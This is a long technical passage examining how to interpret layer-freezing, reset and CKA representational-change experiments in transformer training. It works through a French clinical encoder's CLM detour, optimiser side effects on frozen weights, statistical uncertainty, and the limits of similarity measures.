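If both drops were large, each test would address a weakness of the other. A freeze can cause a drop by slowing training, which a reset cannot do. A reset can cause a drop by putting old weights among layers that have since changed, whereas in a freeze the other layers have the whole phase to adjust.

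Agreement between the tests would not show that the block holds the whole benefit. In the two-weight model that starts at (1, 0), both tests identify $w_2$, although $w_1$ also carries part of the gain. Co-adaptation could also produce two large drops, since the block may be one necessary part of a joint change. A successful transplant into the starting model would be better evidence that the block can carry the benefit alone.

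The two tests could disagree without either being wrong, because only the reset is applied to the model from the free run. The second and third rows of the table describe ordinary network behavior.

In the French case, the MLM-only model could serve as the control for mismatch that the reset would need. Suppose that resetting layers 0–7 lowered the detour model's score by nine points and the MLM-only model's by seven. Most of the drop would then be an effect of any such reset, and only the extra two points would suggest that the detour's advantage relies on those layers. Even two points could be an overestimate, because CLM changed the low layers more than MLM did, and the old weights may fit the detour model less well for that reason alone.

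## Whether freezing itself causes the drop in performance

Freezing layers can lower a model's score even if the training phase didn't need to change them. The optimiser has fewer weights to adjust, each step moves the output by a different amount, and the trainable layers receive different gradients. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0–7 of the French encoder during CLM, the score fell by 2.3 points. Freezing those layers may cause some of that drop under any training objective.

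### Fewer trainable weights

A free run can reach any model that a frozen run can reach, since it could simply leave the same layers alone. The best training loss available to the frozen run is therefore never lower than the best available to the free run. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) works out the size of the cost for a loss that is quadratic near the starting weights. If $\delta$ is the change in the weights, the loss changes by

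$$Q(\delta) = g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ describes the curvature, meaning how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. If only a set of weights $T$ can train, the largest possible reduction in loss is

$$\Delta(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_T^\top H_{TT}^{-1}\, g_T,$$

where $g_T$ and $H_{TT}$ keep only the entries for the weights in $T$.

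Suppose two weights each have a gradient of −1 and a curvature of 1, and let $c$ be the entry of $H$ that links them. Training both can lower the loss by $1/(1+c)$, while training one can lower it by 0.5, whatever $c$ is. With $c = 0$, freezing one weight loses half of the possible reduction. With $c = 0.8$, the two weights are largely interchangeable, so freezing one loses only 10%. With $c = -0.8$, most of the reduction requires moving both, so freezing one loses 90%. The number of frozen weights is the same in all three cases, so it is a poor guide to how much of the reduction is lost.

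This reasoning applies to the lowest training loss a run could reach. Researchers usually measure a downstream score after a fixed number of steps, and freezing layers can raise that score as well as lower it.

### A learning rate chosen for another setup

Researchers usually choose a learning rate that suits the run with no frozen layers, then use it for the frozen run too. Suppose a model computes $(w_1 + w_2)x$ with $x = 1$ and is trained by plain gradient descent on half the squared error. With learning rate $\eta$, each step moves each trainable weight by $\eta$ times the error, so the output moves by $2\eta$ times the error if both weights train and by $\eta$ times the error if one is frozen.

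At $\eta = 0.5$, the free run reaches the target in one step, while the frozen run only halves the error at each step. At $\eta = 1.1$, the free run overshoots and its error grows by 20% per step, while the frozen run overshoots slightly and removes 90% of the error in its first step. The same freeze therefore slows training at one learning rate and lets it converge at the other, although $w_1$ and $w_2$ have identical roles.

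*Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, which presents a set of layer measurements called LayerTracer, reports a case where freezing layers helped. The experiments continued pretraining Qwen3-0.6B-Base on about 262 billion tokens of Chinese text, with the same learning rate in every run. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on two Chinese multiple-choice tests.

| Layers that trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
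|---|---|---|
| All | 26.62 | 25.11 |
| Lower half | 29.40 | 28.25 |
| Upper half | 25.39 | 25.17 |

Freezing the upper half beat full training by about three points on both tests. $D(S)$ for the upper half is therefore negative, at −2.78 on C-Eval. If $D(S)$ measured the share of the benefit stored in the frozen layers, the upper layers would hold a negative share. The model with its upper half frozen and the model with its lower half frozen each had about 0.3 billion trainable weights, so the number of trainable weights cannot explain the difference between them.

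The run with the upper half frozen also ended with the lowest training loss, although the three loss curves were broadly similar. Full training could have reached the same model or a better one but didn't, which points to a difference in optimisation. A lower learning rate might have closed the gap. The experiments did not vary the learning rate, so they can't show whether full training would still do worse at its best learning rate.

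The scores are low. Both tests offer four options per question, and two of the three models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* gives no score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether the best run learned more or just forgot less. Forgetting less seems more likely, because even among the examples of good output, the model completes a sentence about New York by calling it the capital of the United States. Freezing the upper half may have helped mainly by protecting abilities that this training recipe was damaging.

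The comparison would be fairer if researchers tried several learning rates for each run and compared the best results. Few do this for long training phases, probably because it multiplies the compute required.

### Gradient interference

Freezing can also change how much different objectives get in each other's way. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. Suppose that one objective has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and another has $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their dot product is −0.8. Their sum is $(0.2, 0.6)$. For a small step against the sum, the first loss falls at a rate of

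$$(1, 0)\cdot(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2,$$

compared with 1 for a step against its own gradient alone. The second objective has cancelled 80% of the first one's progress. By symmetry, the second objective also keeps only 0.2 of its own.

This step still lowers the total loss, so conflict alone does not make it a bad one. Yu and colleagues argued that conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high. If the second gradient is three times as long, $(-2.4, 1.8)$, the sum is $(-1.4, 1.8)$ and the first objective gets worse at a rate of 1.4. High curvature makes this worse because gradients are accurate only for small steps. An actual step can then improve the dominant objective less, and hurt the other one more, than the gradients predict.

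Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes the other. In the equal-length example, the gradients become $(0.36, 0.48)$ and $(0, 0.6)$, which add up to $(0.36, 1.08)$. This is 1.8 times the original sum, so the step gets longer but keeps its direction. With the longer second gradient, PCGrad does change the direction, and the first objective improves at a rate of 0.36 instead of getting worse. This fits the view that conflict matters most when the gradients differ in size. *CGL* (2026) uses a one-sided version of PCGrad to train a model with SFT and RL together, and changes the SFT gradient only when it conflicts with the RL gradient.

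Now suppose the first number in each gradient belongs to a low layer and the second to an upper layer. Freezing the low layer leaves a gradient of 0 for the first objective and 0.6 for the second. This removes the conflict, and the second objective improves at a rate of 0.36 instead of 0.2, but the first makes no progress. Freezing the upper layer leaves gradients of 1 and −0.8, which are opposed. The first objective still improves at a rate of 0.2, but the second now gets worse at a rate of 0.16. Freezing can therefore either remove a conflict in the layers that still train or make it more severe.

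*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that gradient conflicts between languages concentrate in a few layers of a model. *Recon* (2023) counts how many pairs of tasks have conflicting gradients in each shared layer, then gives each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflicts. It does this because changing the gradients, as PCGrad does, did not stop new conflicts from arising. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) is closer to freezing, since it trains only a subset of the shared weights and fixes the rest to limit interference. Freezing a layer with many conflicts might improve training for reasons unrelated to where the model stores a change.

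Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers in their models that mix attention with recurrent layers, and measured the gradients in the attention layers. These gradients gradually grew to about ten times their size in a model that had never undergone freezing, and unfreezing the recurrent layers reduced the increase. They did not measure whether the larger gradients conflicted. The optimiser's steps would not necessarily be ten times larger either, because optimisers of the Adam family divide each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Still, the result shows that layers outside a frozen block can receive a very different training signal than they get in the free run.

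In the French encoder, CLM and MLM never train at the same time, so their gradients cannot cancel within a step. The return to MLM could still undo useful changes from CLM. If that happened in the low layers, freezing them during the return should have protected the changes and raised the score. Instead, the score fell by 0.4 points, so there is no sign of harmful interference in those layers.

Interference within the CLM phase remains possible. The 10 billion tokens came from four sources, including 7 billion from scientific and clinical literature, 2 billion from synthetic questions and answers, and 0.6 billion from drug package inserts. The sources might push the weights in different directions, and freezing layers 0–7 might shift that conflict to the layers above. Measuring the angles between the sources' gradients in layers 8–21, with and without the freeze, would test this with little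 compute.

### Frozen weights that still move

Whether frozen weights stay fixed, as assumed so far, depends on how the researcher freezes them. A common method is to compute gradients as usual and then set those of the frozen layers to zero. In ordinary gradient descent, a weight with zero gradient doesn't change, but AdamW, the optimiser used to train most transformers, can still change it in two ways.

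One is momentum. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of its gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2.$$

It then moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$, apart from small corrections. When $g$ becomes zero, $m$ shrinks gradually, so the weight keeps moving in its old direction. *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, gives an example with a single weight. The weight stands at −2.6148 after two updates, the first with an ordinary gradient and the second with a gradient of 1,000 entered by hand. The code then sets the gradient to zero, and the next update still moves the weight to −3.1908. The weight stays still only if the code removes the gradient altogether, leaving no value there. According to PyTorch's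 documentation, its optimisers take a step when a gradient is zero and skip the step when there is none.

The other is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. This pull doesn't depend on the gradient, so it continues even when the gradient is set to zero.

Both matter for the French study, because Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers by zeroing their gradients after each backward pass. They used MosaicML's training library, Composer, with a form of AdamW called decoupled AdamW. In MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* (2022), the optimiser skips a weight only if it has no gradient or the user has marked it as not trainable. A weight with a zeroed gradient meets neither condition, so the optimiser does not skip it.

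Momentum could have moved the frozen weights only a little. If the CLM phase began with a new optimiser, the running averages of the frozen weights started at zero and stayed there. In the return to MLM, layers 0–7 would have entered the freeze with momentum left over from CLM, because Touchent and de la Clergerie kept the optimiser's state between the phases. With their settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.98$, each step that a frozen weight takes from leftover momentum is about 0.91 times the size of the one before, even at a constant learning rate. For a weight whose recent gradients were all alike, these steps add up to about ten ordinary steps, in a phase of about 320.

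Weight decay could have had a larger effect, depending on how it was applied. The CLM phase ran for about 3,180 steps, processing 10 billion tokens at about 3.1 million per step. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-4}$ for nearly all of those steps, and weight decay was set to $10^{-5}$.

| Rule | Each step multiplies a weight by | Total shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW | 1 − learning rate × decay = $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0006% |
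| Composer's version | 1 − (learning rate ÷ initial learning rate) × decay = $1 - 10^{-5}$ | about 3% |

Composer uses the second rule. Its source code scales the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to the initial one, which is 1 while the learning rate is at its peak. MosaicML's manual page *DecoupledAdamW* warns users to choose much smaller decay values for this reason, and its default of $10^{-5}$ matches the value in the French study. The optimiser library optimi, whose method Composer inspired, describes the same rule in *fully decoupled weight decay*.

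Touchent and de la Clergerie write that the frozen parameters stayed unchanged. That may well be true, for instance if they also exempted those layers from weight decay, but zeroing the gradients would not have been enough by itself. Without a step like that, the frozen layers would have shrunk by about 3% during CLM. Subtracting layers 0–7 of the saved model from the same layers of ModernCamemBERT would show within minutes whether they changed, provided the saved model comes from the end of the CLM phase, before the return to MLM.

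A 3% shrinkage is small, but it can compound. Attention's contribution to the residual stream passes through two weight matrices in a row, so if both shrink by 3%, the contribution shrinks by about 6% even if the attention pattern stays the same. However, the trainable layers have the whole phase to adjust to this. Layers 8–14 would also have shrunk by 3% when they were frozen, and performance dropped by only 0.4 points. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 2.3-point drop, unless the low layers are much more sensitive to it.

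The same oversight would matter more in a longer run. Training with the settings of *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* takes about a million steps, over which even ordinary AdamW could shrink weights with zeroed gradients by up to a quarter. The paper's frozen runs took over 20% less time than full training, which suggests that the software did not compute gradients for the frozen weights. It is safer to freeze weights this way, leave them out of the optimiser's list, and check afterwards that they have not changed.

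### Freezing the same block under both objectives

Many of these side effects would appear whatever the model was learning, so a researcher can estimate them by freezing the same block under both objectives. For the French encoder, this would mean repeating the MLM-only training with layers 0–7 frozen in the long first phase. Touchent and de la Clergerie did not train that model, so the comparison lacks one of the four models it needs.

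| Objective in the long phase | All layers trainable | Layers 0–7 frozen |
|---|---|---|
| CLM | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| MLM | 58.9 | $x$ (not run) |

With every layer trainable, CLM beats MLM by 2.7 points on these rounded scores. With the low layers frozen, it beats MLM by $59.3 - x$. The part of the CLM benefit that the freeze removes is the difference between these two margins:

$$(61.6 - 58.9) - (59.3 - x) = x - 56.6.$$

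If $x$ is 58.9, freezing the low layers does not lower the MLM score, and the CLM benefit shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.4. If $x$ is 56.6, freezing lowers the score by 2.3 points under both objectives. The CLM benefit then stays at 2.7 points, and the observed drop would not be evidence about CLM in particular. If $x$ is 58.0, freezing removes 1.4 points of the CLM benefit, about half.

A score as low as 56.6 seems unlikely. The starting model scored 56.7, so the upper layers would have to gain nothing from 11 billion tokens of medical text, including a return phase in which every layer trains. Under CLM with the same freeze, the model gained 2.6 points over its starting score. MLM also changes the low layers less than CLM does, so freezing them probably lowers its score less. The missing score is therefore probably well above 56.6, which would support Touchent and de la Clergerie's conclusion.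 But 57.5 to 58.9 is a wide range, and the claim that freezing eliminates the benefit holds only if the score is near the top of it.

The subtraction removes only the side effects of freezing that the two objectives share. Fewer trainable weights and any unintended decay would affect both runs similarly. A poorly suited learning rate might affect them differently, because CLM learns from every token while MLM learns from 30% of them, and the best rate for a frozen run could differ between the two. Trying a few learning rates in each cell would deal with this. The comparison also assumes that side effects lower the score by the same number of points whatever the starting score, so a freeze that lowers a score of 59 by one point would also lower a score of 62 by one point.

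Filling the same four cells for layers 8–14 would improve the comparison between blocks. The 0.4-point drop for the middle layers and the 2.3-point drop for the low layers each include an unknown general effect of freezing, which may be larger for the low layers.

### What a p-value of 0.25 means

The model with frozen low layers scored 59.3, and the MLM-only model scored 58.9. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared them using a paired bootstrap, which redraws the matched results at random many times to estimate how much the average difference would vary. The p-value was 0.25, and they report that they could not reject the hypothesis that the models are equal. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the benefit "disappears entirely" when the low layers are fixed.

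A p-value of 0.25 means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about a quarter of the time. This is weak evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that there is none, because a test this noisy could easily give the same result if the real difference were 0.4 points or one point.

The p-value gives a rough range for the true difference. If the test was two-sided and the errors were about normal, a p-value of 0.25 puts the observed difference 1.15 standard errors from zero. The standard error is then $0.4/1.15$, or about 0.35 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1 points. At the upper end, the frozen model would keep about 40% of the detour's 2.75-point advantage. If the test was one-sided, the interval is wider.

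To show that two models are practically equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would not matter, say half a point, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. This interval extends beyond it, so it is safer to say that freezing the low layers removed most of the measured advantage, though a sizeable part may remain.

### Why more evaluation seeds do not help

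Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the nine runs in each French comparison start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. If that model happened to turn out better than usual, all nine scores would be higher.

Suppose that a researcher makes $r$ separate training runs and fine-tunes each model $n$ times. The standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{tune}}^2}{rn}},$$

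where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the typical variation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{tune}}$ is the variation between fine-tunings of one model. As an invented example, let these be 0.5 and 0.9 points. With one training run and nine fine-tunings, the standard error is 0.58. Someone who looked only at the nine scores would put it at 0.30. Raising the number of fine-tunings to 100 lowers the true figure only to 0.51, while spreading the original nine over three training runs lowers it to 0.42.

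The four-cell comparison needs this even more, because it combines the errors of four models. With one run per cell, the same invented numbers give a standard error of 1.17 points. The 95% interval would extend 2.3 points to either side, almost as large as the CLM benefit. One extra MLM run would be informative but might not settle the question.

One result in the French study suggests how much scores can move for no clear reason. Touchent and de la Clergerie varied the length of the final MLM phase and scored the models on three tasks, again with nine seeds. The MLM-only models scored 70.4, 70.4, 69.7 and 70.4 after final phases of 1, 2, 3 and 5 billion tokens. The 0.7-point dip at 3 billion tokens is probably noise, since the other three scores are identical. Averages over eight tasks should vary less than averages over three, but differences of 0.4 points still deserve caution.

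They also already have two MLM models trained with different seeds, made for comparing representations. Fine-tuning both on all eight tasks would give a first estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ without new pretraining. The estimate might be low because the two models saw the data in the same order and differed only in which tokens were hidden and in dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training.

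Repeated evaluation can be even less informative than repeated fine-tuning. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* reports a standard deviation of zero over five evaluations of each model. The models always chose their most probable answer, so each gave the same answers all five times. The test is therefore repeatable, but a second training run might not favour freezing the upper half again.

### When another seed reverses the result

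*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026), since retitled *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports experiments that froze two layers for only the first 1,000 training steps. The effect on learning addition varied with the seed. The model had 405,000 weights and learned eight tasks at once, including copying and sorting.

Freezing the output layer delayed addition with both seeds, by 14,000 steps with the first. Freezing the input layer sped addition up by 8,000 steps with the first seed but delayed it with the second. This second result rules out the explanation suggested by the first seed alone, that addition depends on early changes in the output layer and that early changes in the input layer only interfere.

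The sizes of the shifts are reason for suspicion even without the second seed. A layer frozen for 1,000 steps misses at most 1,000 steps of training, so lost training time cannot explain a 14,000-step delay. Either the freeze changed the course of training, or the timing varies widely even without a freeze.

Freezing could plausibly cause the drop itself. Billa's learning rate rises from near zero to its peak over the first 1,000 steps, which helps keep early training stable. The frozen layer misses that period and begins to train at the full rate. The eight tasks also compete for the same weights, so an early freeze could change which task shapes a layer first. Both effects have little to do with where the finished model does addition.

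But the timing also varies without any freezing. The unfrozen two-layer model learned this addition task after 7,500 steps in Billa's main results and after 19,500 in the freeze experiment. That 12,000-step gap is larger than the speed-up from freezing the input layer and nearly as large as the delay from freezing the output layer. Repeating the unfrozen run with several seeds first would show how large a shift must be before freezing is the likely cause.

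## Whether changes in representations show where the effect is kept

Researchers often back up a freezing experiment by measuring how far each layer's representations moved during the phase. If they have already saved the finished models, this takes no extra training and has none of the side effects of freezing. Touchent and de la Clergerie chose to freeze layers 0–7 of the French encoder because of such measurements. But a layer's representations can change for reasons that have little to do with where the benefit is, so the benefit may not be in the layers that changed most, even when those are also the layers that had to change.

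### The change in the French encoder

Touchent and de la Clergerie ran 500 clinical texts through the detour model and the MLM-only model. They averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens of a text and computed the divergence between the two models, $1 - \text{CKA}$. Then they divided it by the divergence between two MLM-only models trained with different seeds:

$$r_\ell = \frac{d_\ell(C, M)}{d_\ell(M', M)}$$

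Here $d_\ell$ is the divergence at layer $\ell$, $C$ is the detour model, and $M$ and $M'$ are the two MLM-only models. A ratio of 1 means that switching to CLM moved the layer no further from the MLM-only model than a new seed would have. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0–7 and near 1 in the layers above.

The overall divergences are much closer together, at 56.5% for CLM against MLM and 49.7% for seed noise. The CLM figure varied by only 0.6 points when they extended the return to MLM by 8 billion tokens. They conclude that CLM leaves a lasting imprint, concentrated in the low layers.

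### What the ratio hides

A ratio can be large because the change is large or because the noise is small. Take two layers with invented divergences.

| Layer | CLM against MLM | Seed noise | Ratio | Excess over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.020 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.018 |
| Upper | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.05 |

The low layer has a much higher ratio, but the upper layer has nearly three times the excess. The ratio measures how unusual a change is, and the excess measures how much further apart the representations are, so which column to use depends on the purpose.

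The ratio also had little room to rise in the French encoder's upper layers. Suppose that the overall figures are plain averages over the 22 layers. Divergence cannot exceed 1, so a ratio of at least 5 in layers 0–7 means that seed noise there is at most 0.2. To bring the overall average up to 0.497, seed noise in the other 14 layers must then average at least

$$\frac{22 \times 0.497 - 8 \times 0.2}{14} \approx 0.67.$$

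A layer with that much noise can have a ratio of at most 1.5, whatever CLM does to it, so a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that CLM did nothing special in the upper layers.

Small denominators alone don't explain the low-layer result, though, because Touchent and de la Clergerie also plotted the divergences before dividing them, and only CLM produced large changes in layers 0–7. The exact ratios are less certain, because the noise estimate comes from a single pair of models that saw the same data in the same order. If a second pair differed by 0.004 in the invented low layer instead of 0.002, the ratio would fall from 10 to 5.

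Even a reliable ratio would measure only the size of a difference, and two models can differ from a third by the same amount in unrelated ways. CLM might change the middle layers about as much as a new seed does, but in a more useful direction. The transplants are weak evidence for this, since transplanting the middle layers recovered more of the benefit than transplanting any other block.

The overall divergence doesn't follow the benefit either. The larger French model diverged more, at 67.2%, but gained only 1.2 points from the detour, against 2.8 for the smaller one. The smaller model's lead on three tasks was 1.5 points when its return to MLM lasted 2 billion tokens, 2.4 points at 3 billion and 1.3 points at 5 billion, while the divergence barely changed. Much of the variation in the lead is probably noise. The steady overall divergence is also weak evidence about the low layers, because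 most of it comes from the layers above them.

### Change that a layer inherits

Even a frozen layer's output can change, because its input can. Write $f_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ computes before the phase and $f'_\ell$ for what it computes afterwards, with $h$ and $h'$ for the vectors in the stream. The change in the layer's output then splits into two parts:

$$h'_\ell - h_\ell = \underbrace{f'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})}_{\text{the layer's own change}} + \underbrace{f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{inherited change}}$$

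In the two-layer toy network with its upper layer frozen, one training step raised the lower layer's output from 1 to 1.225 and the upper layer's output from 1.5 to 1.8375. The upper layer's change came entirely from the change in the lower layer's output, but it is larger, at 0.3375 compared with 0.225. Someone who looked only at the size of the changes would wrongly conclude that the upper layer stores the effect.

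The same thing happens in real models. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how far representations moved in models with their bottom half frozen. One measure was Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit another as closely as possible. It runs from 0 for a perfect fit to about 1.41 for unrelated sets. At three depths within the frozen half of CodeGen-350M, the distance was 0.142 or 0.143 after training on next-token prediction, compared with 0.155 to 0.174 at the same depths in the ordinary run. Representations in the frozen layers therefore moved nearly as much as they did when those layers were trained, presumably because the token embeddings below them were still training.

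This matters for the French encoder, where the freeze covered layers 0–7 but apparently not the embeddings. Some of the change measured with CKA in the low layers could have started in the embeddings. Touchent and de la Clergerie could check this by measuring the same divergence in the model whose low layers they froze. If layers 0–7 still diverged strongly from the MLM-only model, most of the change there would not need new weights in those layers. That change would also not be enough to produce the benefit, since the model with frozen low layers lost most of the benefit.

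A researcher can measure a layer's own change by feeding identical vectors to the old and new versions of the layer and comparing the outputs. This comparison gives the first part of the formula and requires only the two saved models.

### Why later layers usually change more

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared the 12-layer BERT before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. They used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, measures how similar the inputs are to one another in each network, then compares those similarities between networks. Most of the change was near the output. For judging entailment, even the second-to-last layer stayed very similar to the original (0.84). For reading comprehension, change grew steeply after layer 7. For parsing, which works out the grammatical links between words,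 change began around layer 4 or 5.

They then froze the embeddings and a growing number of layers from the bottom up. Entailment accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. Reading comprehension got worse once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing declined sooner. The tasks that changed BERT more deeply also needed more trainable layers, which is better evidence than a match on one task would be. But every freeze started at the bottom, so the experiments did not test whether the lower layers could have adapted to the tasks with the top ones frozen.

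Merchant and colleagues warned that similarity scores alone do not show whether a change matters to the task. They also suspected that optimisation partly caused the overall pattern, since gradients can shrink as they pass down from the loss, leaving the lowest layers with the weakest training signal.

Billa tested that suspicion with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, two of which were not transformers. The models had between 125 million and 6.9 billion weights. He compared representations before and after training at seven depths and fitted a straight line to the amount of change at each depth. The slope was positive, meaning that change grew towards the output, in 189 of the 190 runs without his special control.

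Two of the five training setups would tend to produce a positive slope themselves, because one froze the bottom half of the layers and the other gave lower layers smaller learning rates. But the slope was positive in all 38 runs that used the same learning rate throughout the network, so the pattern does not depend on those choices. It also fits the French encoder, where the middle and late layers diverged most before Touchent and de la Clergerie divided the divergence by seed noise.

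### Equalising the updates

Billa's control gives every layer the same relative update. After each step of the optimiser, it rescales the change $\Delta W_\ell$ to layer $\ell$'s weights:

$$\Delta W_\ell \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001.$$

Suppose two layers each have weights of total size 50, and the optimiser would change the first layer's weights by 0.02 and the second's by 0.2. The control multiplies the first update by 2.5 and the second by 0.25, so both have size 0.05 and keep their original directions. If later layers changed more only because they received larger updates, the slope should disappear.

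Whether the slope stayed positive depended on the model and the objective. In BERT, OPT-125m and GPT-2, each layer's MLP receives the residual stream after attention has added to it, and the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 runs. In Pythia-160m and CodeGen-350M, attention and the MLP receive the same input in parallel, and the slope stayed clearly positive in only two of eight runs. The positive slope disappeared more often with objectives that train a model to give matching vectors to two versions of a sentence than with next-token prediction and closely related objectives.

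The difference between the two designs did not last at larger sizes. These are the slopes for next-token prediction.

| Model | Attention and MLP | Ordinary updates | Equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | In sequence | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | In sequence | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | Side by side | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Side by side | 0.174 | 0.265 |

With equalised updates, the smaller Pythia had no slope and the larger one had a steeper slope than OPT-1.3B. Testing only the small models might have suggested that the side-by-side design has no depth pattern of its own. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend, but they exclude a fixed rule based on that design.

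The control has side effects. For the sentence-matching objectives, the gradients in the early layers of left-to-right models are close to zero, and rescaling turns them into full-sized updates made mostly of noise. If the slope disappears in those runs, the cause could be noise added near the input. Equalising the updates also moved representations much further in some models. At 40% of Pythia-160m's depth, the Procrustes distance was 0.956 with equalised updates, compared with 0.088 in the ordinary run.

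In Pythia-160m, the distance rose from 0.373 near the input to 0.956 and then fell to 0.479 at the output. A straight line fitted to such a rise and fall can have a slope of zero, so the model's zero slope does not mean that every depth changed equally.

Billa takes a slope that remains after the control as a sign of depth structure in the representations themselves. The slope could also come from inherited change, because equalising the updates does not stop changes from building up along the residual stream. A later layer's representations can still change more because more trained layers lie below it. Under either explanation, the slope would not show that the later layers' weights hold more of what the model learned.

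### What CKA exaggerates and misses

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, and these need not be the ones that later layers use. Four inputs are enough to show how this can mislead in both directions. Let

$$f = (1,1,-1,-1), \qquad g = (1,-1,1,-1), \qquad k = (1,-1,-1,1).$$

The CKA between a network that has only the feature $f$ and one that has both $f$ and $3g$ is 0.11, although the second network still has $f$ and its next layer could give $3g$ zero weight. The CKA between a network that has $3f$ and $g$ and one that has $3f$ and $k$ is 0.99, although the second network has lost $g$ completely. If a task depends on $g$, that loss matters even though it lowers CKA by only about 0.01.

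Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of the first problem. Moving a single input's vector far enough from the rest can make CKA drop sharply, even if all the other vectors stay put. Shifting a whole group of inputs can also lower CKA sharply while one linear classifier still separates the groups equally well. They also trained networks to have a high or low CKA with little change in the networks' behavior. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar result, that enough irrelevant noise lowers the CKA of otherwise identical representations.

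For the second problem, Davari and colleagues cite *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, in which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt removed the lowest-variance directions from a network's representations. The CKA similarity to the original representations barely dropped, even when the removal made a classifier trained on the representations much less accurate.

Billa's measurements include a change that CKA missed. At 90% of OPT-125m's depth, after next-token training with equalised updates, the Procrustes distance was 0.257 but the CKA divergence was only 0.001. In one of BERT's runs, the Procrustes distance at that depth was almost the same, 0.261, but the CKA divergence was 0.053. In OPT-125m's ordinary run, the final layer accounts for all of the change measured by CKA but only about 56% of the change measured by Procrustes distance. Part of the difference between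 the two measures arises because CKA divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so small changes appear even smaller.

The number of inputs also matters. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* attributes the positive CKA of unrelated representations to the ratio of dimensions to inputs. If the vectors spread evenly over all 768 dimensions of the French encoder, unrelated representations of 500 texts would score about $768/(768+500)$, or 0.61. Real vectors mostly vary along far fewer directions. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the baseline score for unrelated representations depends on this smaller effective dimension, not on the width of the layer. With an effective dimension of 20, the same estimate gives 0.04.

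Researchers can measure the baseline by shuffling the texts for one of the two models, so that the rows no longer match, and recomputing CKA many times. This would matter most in the upper layers of the French encoder. A baseline above zero limits how far apart two models can appear, which further limits how high the ratio can rise. Repeating the analysis with Procrustes distance, and without the few most extreme texts, would show whether the low-layer result depends on properties specific to CKA.

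### When a measured change supports a freeze

Measured change supports a freezing result best when it is measured first and used to make a prediction that could fail. The French measurements, for example, suggested that freezing layers 0–7 would do much more harm than freezing layers 8–14, and it did. Merchant and colleagues found similar agreement across three tasks. Such agreement is not guaranteed, since the layers that changed most in Zhao and colleagues' study were not the best ones to train.

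Agreement of this kind makes it less likely that the contrast between two freezes is due to chance, but it adds little evidence about where the effect is stored. If the low layers changed mainly so that the middle layers could learn something useful, CKA would still show a large change in the low layers, and freezing them would still remove the benefit.

Without a freeze or a reset, a map of representational change is only a guide to which block to test first. It can also be used to predict differences between layers within a block. In the French encoder, the ratios within layers 0–7 range from 5 to 44. If a high ratio marks the changes that the benefit depends on, freezing the two or three layers with the highest ratios during CLM should reduce the benefit more than freezing the same number with the lowest.
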